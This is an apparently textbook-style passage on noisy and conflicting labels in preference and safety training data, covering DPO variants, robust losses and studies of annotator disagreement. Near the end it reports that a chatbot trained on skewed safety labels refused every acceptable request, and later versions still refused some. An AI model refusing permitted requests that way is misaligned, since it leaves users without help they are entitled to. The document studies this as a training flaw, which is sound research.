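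A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The usual way to turn such pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which gives each response a number r, its reward, and assumes that

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

The difference between the two rewards is the margin, m. A margin of 0 means a 50% chance that an annotator prefers A, a margin of 0.85 means 70%, and a margin of 2.20 means 90%.

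A reward model is a language model that outputs a single number, the reward, for a prompt and a response. Developers train it with the loss −ln σ(m), where m is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. This is the cross-entropy loss for a question with two answers. They then use reinforcement learning to train a chatbot to produce responses with high rewards, penalizing it for moving too far from a reference model, which is usually the chatbot before this training.

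*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It uses the fact that the best chatbot for a given reward and penalty satisfies

reward = β × ln(model's probability / reference model's probability) + a term for the prompt,

where β is the strength of the penalty. The prompt term is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the margin:

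m = β × [ln(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))].

Here π is the probability the model gives to a whole response, and π_ref is the probability the reference model gives to it. DPO trains the chatbot directly on the same loss, −ln σ(m), with this margin as m.

### What random flips do to the margin

Suppose that everyone prefers response A to response B, but each label flips with probability e. As for any prompt with conflicting labels, the average loss is lowest when the model's probability for A equals A's share of the labels. That share is 1 − e, so σ(m) = 1 − e and the best-fitting margin is

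m = ln((1 − e) / e).

The table gives this best-fitting margin for several flip rates. The last column shows the factor by which DPO would multiply the reference model's ratio of A's probability to B's at the common setting β = 0.1.

| Flip rate | Best-fitting margin | Probability of preferring A | Change in the ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 90% | × 3.5 billion |
| 20% | 1.39 | 80% | × 1.0 million |
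| 30% | 0.85 | 70% | × 4,800 |
| 40% | 0.41 | 60% | × 58 |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | × 1 |

The factors are large because they apply to whole responses. Over 200 tokens, a factor of 3.5 billion comes to about 0.11 nats per token.

At any flip rate e below 50%, A still gets the higher reward, but the preference for it is weaker. Flips also weaken the preference without reversing it when people are not unanimous. If a share p of them prefers A, the share of labels for A after flipping is e + (1 − 2e) × p. With 20% flips, a 70/30 preference becomes 62/38.

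Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, prove this result for both reward models and DPO. They also trained a reward model on a single pair of responses, with thousands of freshly drawn labels in every batch. At flip rates of 20% and 40%, the probability it assigned to the better response settled near 80% and 60%, respectively.

### One label per pair

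Real datasets rarely contain thousands of labels per pair, and many contain only one. When a pair has only one label, a flipped label stays the same in every epoch, like a fixed random label. A model that can tell the pairs apart can reduce its loss on a flipped pair toward zero by learning a large margin in the wrong direction.

The loss gives flipped pairs extra weight. If a model is 90% confident in the better response, a flipped label pushes on the margin nine times as hard as a correct one. At a flip rate of 10%, these pushes cancel if the model treats the pairs alike. If it can treat the flipped pair separately, the correct pairs no longer offset the stronger push.

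It is also hard to find the flipped labels afterward. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculate how often the best possible test would misjudge whether a label is flipped. They assume that the test knows the true margin d and that flipped and correct labels are equally likely. The error rate is

1 / (1 + e^|d|),

or 30% for a margin of 0.85 and 10% for a margin of 2.20. To find every flip in a dataset of n pairs, the margins must be at least about ln n. For 20,000 pairs this is 9.9, which means that 99.995% of people would have to prefer the same response. With one label per pair, a careless annotator and a sincere minority vote look the same.

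Two studies indicate how much models memorize flipped preferences in practice. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, randomly flipped labels in three preference datasets and trained reward models with 3 billion parameters. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, used DPO to train Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset (HH), which contains conversations in which people compared two replies. The next table shows how often each model gave the higher reward to the response that annotators had chosen. The last two columns show the accuracy to expect if errors carried over in full to new pairs. All figures are percentages.

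| Training | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped | Full carry-over, 20% | Full carry-over, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, HH | 63.3 | 62.9 | 57.0 | 58.0 | 52.7 |
| Reward model, HH | 68.1 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 60.8 | 53.6 |
| Reward model, UltraFeedback | 72.6 | 67.3 | 62.6 | 63.6 | 54.5 |
| Reward model, Skywork | 83.9 | 69.4 | 60.6 | 70.3 | 56.8 |

On HH, flipping 20% of the labels hardly changed how the model ranked the responses, as the formula for the margin predicts. On the Skywork data, the errors appear to have carried over almost completely, but the model was tested on RewardBench, a separate benchmark, so it may also have relied on cues that did not transfer well. With 40% of the labels flipped, the small margin may also have lowered accuracy without any memorization, as with the flipped Yelp reviews.

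*Two Minds Better Than One* also tracked the loss on individual pairs during training. Noisy pairs tended to have a high and fluctuating loss, so the reward models had not simply memorized their labels. The researchers sorted pairs into those with a low loss, those with a high loss and low accuracy, and those on which the model's predictions were nearly random. A chatbot trained with a reward model built only on low-loss pairs won 64.3% of its comparisons on harmlessness, compared with 40.3% for one whose reward model was built on all pairs. People also found many of the pairs in the nearly random group hard to judge, so filtering by loss removes ambiguous pairs as well as mislabeled ones.

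### Conservative and robust losses

If a developer knows roughly how many labels are flipped, the loss can take this into account. Let L(chosen, rejected) be the ordinary DPO loss and L(rejected, chosen) the loss with the label reversed. Conservative DPO, or cDPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes the two for an assumed flip rate ε. Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, give it as

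cDPO loss = (1 − ε) × L(chosen, rejected) + ε × L(rejected, chosen).

Label smoothing turns each hard label into a soft label of 1 − ε and ε. The model no longer gains from unlimited confidence in any label, so a flipped pair does less harm. But smoothing does not undo the flips. If 30% of labels are flipped and ε is also 30%, the average target is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%, and the best-fitting margin falls from 0.85 to 0.32.

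Robust DPO, or rDPO, comes from *Provably Robust DPO* (2024). It subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

rDPO loss = [(1 − ε) × L(chosen, rejected) − ε × L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε).

When ε equals the true flip rate, the average of this loss over correct and flipped labels equals the DPO loss on clean labels, because the terms for the reversed preference cancel. This correction works only on average, and on a single pair the loss falls without limit as the model becomes more confident in the recorded label. If the model can distinguish the pairs, the loss therefore rewards memorizing the flips even more than ordinary DPO does.

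Wang and colleagues avoid this with a loss that models the flip itself:

loss = −ln(σ(m) + a × σ(−m)), where a = ε / (1 − ε).

For ε = 20%, a is 0.25 and the loss on any label is at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The gradient from a label therefore shrinks once the model gives that label a very low probability. The DPO version is called UDPO.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) found that ordinary DPO is not very robust to flipped pairs. It introduced another variant, Dr. DPO, which adds a parameter that changes how much each pair counts and does not require a flip rate.

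### How much flipped labels cost a chatbot

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B with low-rank adapters on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback for two epochs. A separate reward model compared each model's responses to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means equal quality. Luo and colleagues gave both rDPO and cDPO the true flip rate, which developers rarely know.

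| Method | No added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

DPO's steady decline could mean that the model learned wrong preferences or that it learned the right ones too weakly. The cDPO results suggest that weak learning was at least part of the reason. Smoothing reduces how much the model can lower its training loss by memorizing flipped labels, yet cDPO did worse than DPO at every flip rate, as would be expected from its smaller target margins.

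Luo and colleagues' RW-DPO reduces the weight of pairs whose label the model strongly contradicts. The earlier PLC-DPO uses each pair's margin to estimate whether its label is correct, flipped or a tie, and mixes the corresponding losses. Even with 30% of labels flipped, both methods beat DPO trained on clean labels, but neither was good at finding the flips. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped pairs and 11% to 13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO spread its correction so evenly that flipped pairs received no more than their proportional share. Both methods also beat DPO when no flips were added, so some of their advantage must come from something other than correcting those flips, perhaps from handling mistakes already in UltraFeedback or from limiting overconfidence in general.

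Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge Llama-3.2-3B's responses after preference training against its responses from before. On HH, DPO's win rate fell from 85.4% with no added flips to 69.8% with 40% of labels flipped. The decline was about as large for cDPO (85.3% to 70.9%) but smaller for rDPO (88.0% to 84.4%) and UDPO (90.8% to 85.6%). rDPO's theoretical weakness on single labels evidently had little effect in these runs, possibly because training ended before the model could memorize many pairs.

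### Flips that depend on length

Cho and colleagues also flipped labels based on response length, so that the dataset favored shorter responses. They measured the percentage of test pairs that each model ranked correctly.

| Labels flipped | DPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr. DPO, random flips | Dr. DPO, flips by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 51.7 | 65.4 | 62.1 |
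| 20% | 62.9 | 54.3 | 64.2 | 49.2 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 54.3 | 62.7 | 48.3 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 44.9 |

Length-dependent flips at a 10% rate reduced DPO's accuracy more than random flips at 40%. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because accuracy was slightly higher at 20% and 30% than at 10%, but all four length-dependent results are well below those for random flips at the same rate.

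A small number of such flips can reverse the apparent preference for longer responses. Suppose annotators prefer the longer response in 55 of 100 pairs. If a researcher flips ten of those 55 labels, the shorter response wins 55 times, and a model can lower its loss by favoring short responses. Flipping ten of the 100 labels at random would leave the longer response ahead, with about 54 wins. As with the keyword-labeled headlines in Hausa, the model can learn the errors as a rule and apply it to new inputs without memorizing any example.

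Dr. DPO ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly. A method that discounts labels to which the model assigns low probability can backfire here, because once the model has learned to favor short responses, those labels are often the correct ones.

GAPO, the method Cho and colleagues propose, gives less weight to pairs whose margin shrinks most after a slight change to the model's parameters. It reached 58.3% with 20% length-dependent flips, but only 52.0% with 40%, where it matched DPO. In a run with 20% random flips, 30.1% of the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs had flipped labels, so most of the pairs GAPO discounted had correct labels.

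### Flipped labels in safety training

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, flipped up to 40% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset of safer and less safe responses. They trained Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-3B on the altered dataset and tested them on clean data. DPO's win rate fell sharply as more labels were flipped. Robust losses slowed the decline, but their win rates also fell noticeably at high flip rates.

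The researchers' method, ShaPO, did better at every flip rate. It uses a linear probe to find the 1% of neurons most related to safety and trains the model to keep its loss low even when those neurons' weights change slightly. The best results came from a version that replaces the human labels with scores from an existing reward model. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses does not change this version's loss as Yang and colleagues write it, so flipped labels cannot affect it. The reward model had also been trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, but without the added flips, so this version's success shows the value of a cleaner source of labels more than an ability to learn from bad ones.

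The choice of loss strongly affected safety even without added flips. After training on the original labels, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe replies to 26.6% of test prompts with DPO, 37.9% with cDPO and 6.6% with rDPO, according to one automatic judge. Mistakes in the original labels may explain some of the difference. But rDPO also keeps widening the margin after DPO's training signal has faded, while cDPO stops early, so the three losses could rank the same way on clean data. A lower rate of unsafe replies therefore does not prove that a loss has corrected any labels.

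### When annotators disagree

All of these methods assume that each pair has a right answer and that some labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues cite estimates that 20% to 40% of preference pairs are noisy, and they attribute the noise to carelessness, social bias and a lack of knowledge. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examine the individual votes behind two datasets and reach a different conclusion. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each.

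The researchers counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different responses, leaving out pairs where everyone saw at most a slight difference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. The researchers then read 100 divided pairs from each dataset to work out the causes, and their classifications of 50 more agreed moderately well. The table shows the percentage of divided pairs with each of the main causes, excluding refusals and safety. A pair can have several causes.

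| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38 | 44 |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20 | 32 |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20 | 22 |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14 | 22 |
| Technical level | 10 | 10 |
| Errors in a response | 14 | 24 |

One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other 53. Annotators disagreed about which was better, and neither choice is a mistake. Even when a response contained an error, annotators could miss it or disagree about how much it mattered.

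### Why one reward cannot show a split

In theory, a Bradley–Terry model trained on every vote should learn a smaller margin for a divided pair than for a unanimous one. Developers often train on the majority choice instead, which gives a three-to-one vote the same label as a unanimous one. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct both ways and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

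Neither training method produced a model that could tell divided pairs from agreed ones. The researchers treated a small margin as a sign of division and measured how well it separated the two groups using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority verdicts scored 0.458 and the one trained on all votes scored 0.438.

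Training on all votes made the model less confident. On pairs where annotators agreed, its average probability for the response it favored fell from 79% to 67%. It seems to have learned that people often disagree but not which pairs they disagree on, so the change is closer to a new output prior than to an estimate of each pair's vote shares.

A single score per response also leaves out how much annotators disagree. If two annotators give one response scores of 1 and 5 and another response scores of 3 and 3, both average 3. The margin is zero, just as it would be if both annotators thought the responses were equally good. Other scoring methods have the same problem. In HelpSteer2, a model that predicted average scores on a five-point scale separated the two responses by 1.57 points when annotators agreed. When annotators had strong and opposite preferences, the gap was still 1.34, compared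 with 0.86 for pairs that most annotators considered tied.

### Rewards with a mean and a variance

To represent disagreement, Zhang and colleagues let the reward model predict a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response. An annotator's view of the difference between two responses then follows a bell curve with

mean = μ_A − μ_B and variance = s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ × s_A × s_B.

The correlation ρ reflects that annotators who like one response may also like a similar one. In training, ρ depends on how many annotators called the pair a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. Training matches the resulting probabilities to the annotators' votes.

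Suppose two responses have the same mean. If the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of annotators will call a tie and almost none will have a strong preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call a tie and 23% will strongly prefer each response. A single-valued model would give a margin of zero in both cases.

The researchers detect divided pairs by subtracting a multiple of the two standard deviations from the gap between the means. A low result suggests that annotators are split. The table compares this model with the single-valued one and with a classifier that predicts the distribution of annotators' scores on a scale from 1 to 5. Accuracy is the share of individual votes that a model predicts correctly.

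| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single value, majority verdicts | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Single value, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution of scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The mean-and-variance model detects some of the disagreement with no loss of accuracy. Its AUROC of about 0.6 is low, so a developer could use the model to select pairs for more annotation but could not rely on it to decide which pairs are divided. An older version, trained only on which response each annotator preferred, ignored ties and the strength of preferences and was much less accurate, at 53.3% on MultiPref.

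### Correcting mistakes or removing dissent

The robust losses can do harm if they treat sincere disagreement as noise. With an assumed flip rate ε, the correction by Wang and colleagues turns an observed vote share p into

(p − ε) / (1 − 2ε),

up to a maximum of 100%. If 70% of annotators sincerely prefer one response and the developer assumes 20% flips, the model's target becomes 83%. With an assumed rate of 30%, it becomes 100%, and the minority disappears. Wang and colleagues recommend setting the rate high enough to cover any likely noise, which is safe under their assumption that everyone would agree if there were no errors. On divided pairs, a higher setting makes the model more certain than the people it learned from.

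Win rates are unlikely to show this. Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to judge pairs from MultiPref, and it named a winner in 73.1% of the pairs on which annotators agreed and 73.8% of the pairs on which they were divided. Automatic judges also produced the win rates for the robust losses, so a chatbot could score well by matching the majority's preferences more consistently.

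## How often and why annotators disagree about safety

The losses that correct for flipped preference labels treat every minority vote as an error. Whether that is reasonable for safety data depends on why annotators disagree. Some misunderstand the task, some interpret vague instructions differently, and some hold different views about what is harmful.

### How annotators label an answer

BeaverTails, a public dataset from Peking University, is a typical example of this labeling. To build it, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) took provocative questions that people had written to test chatbots and had a language model write several answers to each. A team of about 70 paid annotators then checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. A pair counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category.

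In one example from the instructions, someone asks whether it is illegal to drink and drive. The answer is that it is, "but please drive slowly when you do", and the correct label is "unsafe". In another, someone asks what happened on January 6th and gets a false account of a Ukrainian election. The correct label is "safe", because factual errors count only if they concern personal safety, the law or morality.

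In the smaller version of the dataset, a single annotator labeled each of the 30,207 pairs, so disagreement cannot be measured. In the larger version, each pair has 3.34 labels on average. Annotators agreed on the safety label 81.68% of the time, compared with 61% to 62% when they ranked answers by harmlessness or helpfulness. About 55% of the safety labels are "unsafe", so two people who labeled at random with that frequency would agree 51% of the time. If all annotators started from the same correct label and randomly flipped it about 10% of the time, they would agree about as often as observed.

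### What a single label hides

A question and its answer can each be harmful or harmless, but a single label has only two values. The table shows how the label depends on what the annotator judges.

| Exchange | Answer alone | Question and answer together, under BeaverTails rules | Anything harmful in the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, refusal | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Prejudiced remark, change of subject | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
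| Harmful request, instructions | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmless question, dangerous advice | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The BeaverTails instructions require an answer to oppose or discourage any prejudice in the question, so changing the subject is not enough. If annotators follow different rules, they will agree about a chatbot that explains how to commit a crime but disagree about one that refuses. A single label leaves out the type and severity of the harm, and whether other annotators would have agreed.

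*SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of whether chatbots refuse unsafe requests, asks annotators only whether a reply contains substantial content that directly resolves the request. They label such replies "compliance" and all others, including nonsense, "refusal". This makes clear which part to judge, but whoever selects the requests must then decide what is harmful.

### More than 100 raters per conversation

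Most annotation projects use three to five raters per item, too few to show how opinions are split. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected over 2.5 million ratings of 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Raters in India and the United States gave 60 to 70 ratings to each of 990 conversations. The researchers also recruited 123 Americans of different ages and racial groups, who each rated all of the other 350. They later excluded 19 of these raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

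The total is so large because it counts answers to individual questions. For the 350 conversations, each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. A single "yes" made that rater's overall verdict "unsafe". Just over 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

This rule biases verdicts toward "unsafe" even when raters rarely make mistakes. If a rater has an independent 1% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each of the 16 questions, about 15% of harmless conversations will get an "unsafe" verdict (1 − 0.99¹⁶).

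Even so, the raters as a group were more lenient than Google's safety experts. The majority verdict differed from the expert label in 34% of the conversations. In 30%, only the expert judged the conversation unsafe, and in 4% only the majority did. The experts write guidelines for raters, so they may have applied the policy more accurately, or they may simply have been stricter. The researchers selected adversarial conversations, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary chats.

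### Differences between groups of raters

In one of the 350 conversations, a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when they return. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 61 of 104 raters called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racist violence in the United States explains the difference. But with only 23 Black and 25 White raters, a gap this large would appear by chance in a few of the 350 conversations.

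Homan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 1,340 conversations, with a separate baseline for each rater and each conversation because some people are stricter and some conversations are worse. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations of the two did. South Asian women were less likely than White raters to call a conversation safe, while East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call one unsafe. The paper also reports about 35% fewer "safe" ratings with each step up in age group, although one of its figure captions gives the opposite direction.

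Rater and conversation baselines explained about 59% of the variation in ratings, and adding demographic information raised this only to about 60%. People in the same group therefore still differ considerably, and their group adds little information once the model accounts for how each person usually rates.

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, offer a way to separate shared views from random error:

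group association = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

Random mistakes lower both kinds of agreement, so the ratio stays near 1. The ratio rises above 1 when members of a group share a view that others do not. To rule out chance, the researchers randomly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters many times, keeping the ratings unchanged, and recalculated the ratio each time. On the same 350 conversations, some groups differed from the rest by more than chance would explain.

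### Inferring each annotator's rules

Demographic patterns do not show which features of a conversation an annotator objects to. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) try to infer these features from the labels alone. They first used five language models as annotators, including GPT-4o and three small Qwen models. Each pair of models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of BeaverTails samples.

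The researchers argue that people disagree at least as much as models do, so 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if different people relabeled the dataset. The 18.3% disagreement rate in the larger version of BeaverTails is consistent with this estimate, since it would give about 5,500 conflicting labels among the 30,207 pairs in the smaller version. But the models received only an instruction to classify the text as "safe" or "unsafe", without definitions, so a detailed policy might have reduced their disagreement.

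To model the annotators, the researchers had GPT-4o list the words and phrases in BeaverTails that matter for safety. They merged similar ones, such as "bullets" and "gunpowder", until 483 concepts remained, and represented each text as a list of the roughly ten concepts it contained. They then fitted a simple model to each annotator's labels. The model predicts "safe" unless certain concepts appear. For example, one of the rules fitted to GPT-4o's labels predicts "unsafe" if a text mentions weapons, and another if it combines types of drugs with an exchange of goods. An alternative version of the model adds up a weight for each concept.

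The paper's headline accuracy of over 80% does not hold for every annotator. On the part of BeaverTails about drugs and weapons, the weighted version correctly predicted 81% or 82% of the labels from three of the five language models, but only 73% and 76% for the other two. On a second dataset, WildGuardMix, no fitted model exceeded 80% for any of the five. These errors are about as common as the disagreements between annotators, so a difference between two sets of rules may come from imperfect fitting.

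A controlled test gives more reason to trust the method. Oesterling and colleagues told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. As expected, the rules fitted to the first run's labels relied on drug concepts, and those fitted to the second run's labels relied on weapon concepts.

### Three sources of disagreement

The researchers then fitted rules to each human rater's labels for the 350 DICES conversations and compared them with rules fitted to the expert labels. They distinguished three reasons for disagreement.

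Some annotators do the task incorrectly. The DICES raters were supposed to judge the chatbot's last reply, but some consistently chose "unsafe" when the user had said something harmful and the chatbot had responded safely. Better training or quality control could correct this.

In other cases the policy is unclear. Some raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of rejecting a harmful remark, and others objected when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered both acceptable, but the policy did not clearly cover either, so the developer needs to rewrite it.

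Annotators may also disagree because they have different values. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied kindly about the wonders of nature, then asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. A clearer policy could make annotators label such cases consistently, but someone would have to decide whose view to adopt.

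These categories overlap. The flat-Earth case could reflect different values, or different readings of a policy that is vague about changing the subject. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what annotators disagree about but not why. They also appear to have used all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues excluded, so some of the rules may reflect careless rating.

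Most demographic groups had rules that flagged conversations the overall majority considered safe. A majority vote removes these objections from the training data. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the groups' rules to the majority's. Because the added rules can only make a verdict stricter, the combined policy would still flag everything the majority flags, even where a group considers the majority too cautious.

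### Which disagreements resemble random labels

A rater who clicks the wrong button or guesses when tired makes errors unrelated to the content, much like random flips. A rater who gives every conversation the same label also ignores the content, but shifts the overall share of "unsafe" labels. A rater who judges the user instead of the chatbot makes errors mainly when the user says something harmful, so a model can learn the mistake as a rule, as with the headlines that a program had labeled by keyword.

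Unclear wording and different values also leave patterns in the labels, unlike random errors. Suppose that 10,000 replies are all safe under the developer's policy, but careless annotators mark 10% of them "unsafe" at random. The best prediction for a model that does not memorize individual labels is a 10% chance of "unsafe" for every reply, which gives an average loss of 0.325 nats.

Now suppose that half of the annotators consider every change of subject unsafe, and that each reply goes to one annotator at random. About 1,000 replies again receive the label "unsafe", but all of them change the subject. A model that predicts a 50% chance of "unsafe" for replies that change the subject, and almost 0% for the rest, has an average loss of 0.139 nats. The model can therefore lower its loss by learning to recognize changes of subject.

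*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) found such a pattern outside safety. Three people and 13 language models classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The models disagreed most about the texts that also divided the people. Disagreements caused by independent mistakes would not have clustered on the same texts. Clarifying a vague set of instructions increased agreement among people and between people and models.

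### What developers report

Ji and colleagues at first asked annotators to judge safety and rank the answers in one step. The researchers rejected every batch for the first two weeks. They and the annotators disagreed about whether a factual error makes an answer harmful, and about how a chatbot should discuss topics such as marijuana legalization and gun control. Over two months, agreement between annotators and researchers rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Ji and colleagues attribute much of the increase to splitting the task into two stages and the safety judgment into a series of yes/no questions.

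Higher agreement of this kind may not mean that people's views are less divided. To join the project, annotators had to match at least 90% of the researchers' answers on a test, and about 70 of 200 candidates made the final team. Ji and colleagues note that the annotators' similar cultural backgrounds may narrow the range of preferences in the data. They did not require complete agreement, partly because requiring it could have added more of the researchers' own biases.

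OpenAI had similar difficulties. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) explain that annotators may fall back on personal biases when instructions are incomplete. In one experiment, some annotators preferred replies about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. The team reviewed samples of the labels every week to find gaps in the instructions.

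Annotators rated four replies to each prompt, but the instructions did not specify how often the replies to acceptable requests should include a refusal, a gap that became visible only after training. Only a third of this data contained a low-rated refusal, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good examples of refusing as bad ones. Although safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training data, the resulting chatbot refused every acceptable request in the test set, which could have happened even if every label had been correct.

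The researchers added more bad refusals and retrained the chatbot. In a human evaluation, it still refused about 15% of acceptable requests but produced no unsafe content. They also trained a chatbot with an automatic grader that checked replies for simple features, such as an apology or judgmental language. It refused only 3% of acceptable requests, but 2.7% of its replies were unsafe.

Detailed rules did not remove all disagreement about what the chatbot should do. Human annotators agreed on 85% of the prompts that an automatic system marked as acceptable to answer. Mu and colleagues add that safety guidelines change as models and their uses change, so a label that was correct when an annotator gave it can later contradict the policy. A chatbot they trained with outdated safety data also refused too many acceptable requests.

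## Training a model on split safety votes

When raters disagree about whether a chatbot should answer a request, a developer still has to turn their votes into training labels. Most training methods treat the disagreement the same way whether it comes from mistakes, vague instructions or different values. The method determines how much of the disagreement reaches the model.

### Five ways to use the votes

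Suppose five raters judge each of 1,000 equally borderline prompts, and each rater labels any given prompt "refuse" with a probability of 0.6. The developer can train on the majority verdict, one rater's label, every vote as a separate hard label, or the vote shares as a soft label. The developer can also train a model with a separate output to predict each rater's labels.

A majority of the five says "refuse" with a probability of

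10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683.

Voting therefore labels about 683 prompts "refuse" and 317 "comply", although the prompts are alike in every relevant way. Each prompt now has only one label, but the labels still contradict each other across prompts. Larger panels would make the labels more consistent, with 85% "refuse" for 25 raters and about 98% for 101, but would also hide the 40% of raters who disagree.

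The table shows what each method gives the model to learn from. The last column is the refusal rate that minimizes the loss for a model that treats the prompts as the same.

| Method | Training labels for the 1,000 prompts | Best refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | About 683 "refuse", 317 "comply" | 68% |
| One rater's label | About 600 "refuse", 400 "comply" | 60% |
| Every vote as a hard label | About 3,000 "refuse", 2,000 "comply" | 60% |
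| Soft label | 1,000 vote shares that average 0.6 | 60% |
| One output per annotator | Each rater's own votes | 60%, averaged over the outputs |

If the model can tell the prompts apart, it can memorize their labels. Soft labels reduce this problem but do not remove it. All five raters agree by chance on about 88 of the prompts, and a model that reproduced those vote shares would assign 100% probability to one label on prompts that divide people 60/40.

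Separate outputs for each rater can help distinguish uncertainty from disagreement when the vote shares are the same. A 60% share for "refuse" could mean that each rater is unsure and says "refuse" 60% of the time, or that 60% of raters always say "refuse" to such prompts and the rest never do. With enough labels from each rater, the outputs would all be near 0.6 in the first case and near either 1 or 0 in the second.

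### Image labels with about 50 votes each

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared several of these methods on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each classified by about 50 people. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights for 200 epochs on 80% of the images and tested it on the rest. The table gives averages over ten runs. Divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's probabilities and the annotators' vote shares, so lower is better.

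| Training labels | Divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.575 | 85.7% |
| Majority vote with label smoothing | 0.473 | 85.9% |
| Soft labels | 0.356 | 86.9% |
| One vote drawn afresh each epoch | 0.352 | 87.0% |

Label smoothing, which softens every image's label by the same amount, produced almost half the improvement that soft labels did, so part of the problem with majority labels is that they make the model overconfident in general. The rest of the improvement required information about which images people disagree about.

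The researchers also trained on the real votes as hard labels, an approach they call multipass. The network trains on a different person's vote in each epoch and starts again after using them all. The average loss against the annotators' votes was 0.494 nats, compared with 0.510 for soft labels. The two figures come from different numbers of runs, and none of the hard-label methods differed significantly from the others or from soft labels. A developer who has the individual votes can therefore use ordinary hard-label training without measurably worse results.

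The votes must keep changing, however. The loss was 0.503 when training used a new vote every epoch, 0.546 when each vote stayed in place for five epochs, 0.605 for ten and 0.669 for fifty. With fifty epochs per vote, the network trained on only four votes per image. The rise in loss is consistent with the network beginning to memorize each vote before the next one replaced it.

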